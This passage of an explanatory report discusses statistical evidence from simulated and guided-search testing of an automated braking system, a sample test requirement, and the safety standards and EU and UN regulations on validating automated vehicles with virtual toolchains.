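A guided search that finds no failures can be stronger evidence of robustness than the same number of random runs without a failure. Random testing needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of hitting a region that fills 0.01% of the scene space. In the invented results above, the search found 18 of 20 such faults in 3,995 runs when the scores led towards them. A guided search is therefore useful to a developer who wants to know whether a particular kind of fault remains, provided its ability to find such faults has been measured.

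The same result can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Zhao and colleagues distinguish tests designed to find defects, which usually don't account for how often a situation occurs in operation, from acceptance tests, which depend on that frequency. A guided search is designed to find defects, so it can't replace an acceptance test.

Importance sampling can also estimate the failure rate without sampling directly from the operational distribution. Zhao and colleagues describe dividing the scenes into groups, estimating the failure rate in each and weighting it by how often the group occurs. In the running example, 1% of scenes with the sun below 3 degrees fail. If such scenes make up 2% of real approaches, they contribute 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate. The 2% has to come from traffic and weather data, because a search over the program cannot supply it.

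Neither kind of evidence covers an attacker who acts outside the modelled space. The program has no parameter for a printed patch on the back of the stopped car, for example, so it would never generate one, however long the search ran. Even within that space, a failure rate of 0.1% is only an average, and an attacker who can choose the paint, the time and a wet day can make the running example fail every time.

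If testers add patches to the program, the search provides evidence about attackers who use such patches, but not about attackers who use a projector. An argument from the vehicle's design can cover attacks that nobody has listed. In the earlier variant with a radar that never misses an obstacle within 15 metres, the car can stop from 56 km/h even if the camera detects nothing, so at 50 km/h an attack that only hides the stopped car from the camera can't cause a crash. This argument depends on the radar, so it also needs evidence that an attacker can't blind or deceive the radar.

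### A sample requirement

The table below is a sample requirement for the running example:

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| System | Braking software 4.2, with the network weights and camera settings of the production car |
| Scenario program | The nine-line Scenic program, version 1.3, with four independent, uniform parameters |
| Failure criterion | The test car touches the stopped car or doesn't stop within the time limit. An aborted run also counts as a failure |
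| Sampler and budget | 2,995 independent random scenes, then 1,000 runs of cross-entropy search, with a tenth of each round drawn from the whole scene space |
| Strength of the guided search | The same cross-entropy search has found 59 of 59 planted faults, each filling 0.1% of the scene space |
| Controls | 1,000 random scenes without a stopped car |
| Stopping rule | The test ends at the first failure or when the budget is used up. After a repair, it starts again with new random scenes, and the test record lists every attempt |
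| Simulator validation | 59 randomly chosen simulated passes, repeated on a test track in the same conditions, plus the 20 simulated passes with the lowest scores |
| Required result | No failure in simulation or on the track, and no emergency braking in the control scenes |

If 2,995 independent random runs produce no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, but only for that program and simulator. The system in the running example fails in exactly 0.1% of scenes, so it would pass this part of the test 5% of the time. In those cases, the guided search would almost certainly find a failure, because the system's scores fall gradually towards the failing region.

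Counting aborted runs as failures prevents a tester from quietly dropping scenes in which the software hangs. If the simulator caused the abort, the tester can document the fault and rerun the same scene. Without a record of every attempt, a developer could repeat the test until the system passed and report only the pass. In five attempts, the unrepaired system would have a 23% chance of passing the random runs at least once.

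The track tests are the weakest part. If 59 randomly chosen simulated passes are repeated on the track and all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of simulated passes would fail in reality. The real failure rate could still be close to 5%, about fifty times the simulated limit. As the comparison of simulated and real failures showed, closing that gap by testing alone takes about 3,000 real runs, so the simulator would no longer reduce the amount of real testing needed. Zhao and colleagues propose combining the statistics with evidence about the simulator's physical models and the quality of its development, but leave a formal method to future work.

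Measuring the guided search takes the most computing time, at 59,000 runs, or 41 days on one computer at a minute per run. The tester can reuse the measurement for later software versions as long as the search settings and the kinds of plausible fault stay the same.

A requirement that covers an attacker who chooses the paint and the time of day needs a different form, such as limiting the failure probability to 5% for every choice. The tester could combine 20 paint values with 20 sun elevations and run each of the 400 combinations 59 times with random wetness and offset, for a total of 23,600 runs. Two of the combinations would lie in the running example's failing region, where a fifth of the runs fail because the road is wet, so the test would almost certainly expose them. It would not cover values between the grid points.

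### Safety standards for carmakers

ISO 21448, the source of the distance rule for test fleets, became a full international standard in 2022 and covers failures such as a detector missing a car in glare. As Betschinske and colleagues summarize it, a developer first sets an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, then chooses test methods and pass marks to show that the system meets it. The methods have to cover the relevant scenario space sufficiently.

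The standard treats known and unknown hazardous scenarios separately. For known ones, it recommends checking parts such as sensing and planning, as well as the whole system. For unknown ones, its recommended methods include exploring real traffic and long fleet tests. A search over a scenario program can turn an unknown combination of known parameters into a known scenario, but it can't find a hazard that depends on something the program leaves out, which is a good reason for the standard's emphasis on real driving. After release, the manufacturer also has to monitor whether the estimate of the remaining risk was accurate.

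ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses the safety of AI components in road vehicles. It calls for developers to give a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a trained component meets its safety requirements, and it also covers the data used for training and testing. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that has not gone through ISO's full process for an international standard, and ISO reviews it within three years.

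UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products with a third edition from 2023, requires a safety case. This is an argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The standard sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of runs. A developer who uses simulation results as evidence has to justify why they can be trusted for that purpose. The sample requirement would fit into such a safety case, but so would a much weaker one if the assessor accepted it. All three standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

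### European rules on virtual toolchains

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, so it would apply to the running example only if the braking system were part of such a driving system. Its definition of critical scenarios mentions camera glare from low sunlight. The manufacturer has to show that the system doesn't increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The overall comparison depends on how often scenarios occur, which a guided search doesn't measure.

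Manufacturers may use simulation, particularly for scenarios that are hard to stage on a track or on public roads. They must show that the simulator is valid for the scenario and that its results correlate with physical tests. Simulation can't replace the mandatory physical tests, which include approaching a stationary car. The approval authority must carry out or witness at least those tests.

The tests also include a safeguard against the overcautious detector described earlier. The vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch.

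Part 4 of the regulation's Annex III sets out how to judge a virtual toolchain, the set of simulation tools used for validation. It lists five properties: what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, how sound their data and algorithms are, what training their users need, and whether they suit the system and its operating conditions. Several of its detailed requirements address problems that came up in earlier sections:

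| Problem | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Results from an outdated simulator version | Store every version used for certification data and trace results to their version |
| Runs that don't repeat | Characterise the variance of random models and make exact reruns possible |
| Unrealistic behaviour for some parameter values | Explore the simulator's inputs widely enough to find such combinations |
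| Differences between simulation and reality | Compare measures such as detection rate or braking onset with real data |
| Remaining uncertainty | Quantify it and add safety margins where necessary |

The third requirement amounts to a search for failures of the simulator. The manufacturer, not the European Commission, decides during its analysis how closely simulated and real results have to agree, and it has to justify that threshold. The validation scenarios must also be sufficient for the toolchain to behave the same way outside them, which no finite set of comparisons can prove.

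Part 4 concerns the simulator and has no measure of how likely a search is to find an existing fault. Elsewhere, the regulation requires authorities to check that validation plans are robust enough and cover the chosen scenarios reasonably, but it gives no number. The hazard analysis it requires must include cyberattacks and intentional tampering with the driving system. It is less clear whether this includes painting a parked car or putting a patch on it without touching the driving system.

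The regulation remains in force. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it in March 2026, mainly to add rules for automated valet parking. The Commission wants to free vehicles with this feature from the existing limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type. The amendment left the rules on virtual toolchains unchanged.

### United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum approved two texts because some countries approve vehicle types before sale, while others, including the United States, leave certification to manufacturers.

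The first text, a UN Regulation for countries with type approval, was not yet binding in autumn 2026. In a notice to the treaty's members, the United Nations (2026) reported receiving the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 28 July. The draft will be considered adopted unless enough members object within six months of the notice, so adoption can't be final before late January 2027.

The second is a global technical regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page in an online collection of vehicle-regulation documents, summarises its requirements as a safety management system, a documented safety case, monitoring after release, and a combination of virtual, track and real-world testing. American officials planned to publish the draft for public comment, and China is preparing more detailed national rules based on it.

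Both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass marks, as a co-chair of the expert group explained in a session report collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This gives manufacturers freedom in how they use simulation, but two authorities could judge the same null result differently. The rules set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A proposed amendment to the global text, dated 10 June 2026 and listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

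The United Nations regulation on driver control assistance systems, in which the driver remains responsible, already has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains used for simulation.

Much of the practical detail for the new rules will come from a guidance document. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a draft on the evidence manufacturers should provide and how authorities in different countries can apply the rules consistently. The draft is scheduled for discussion in September 2026.
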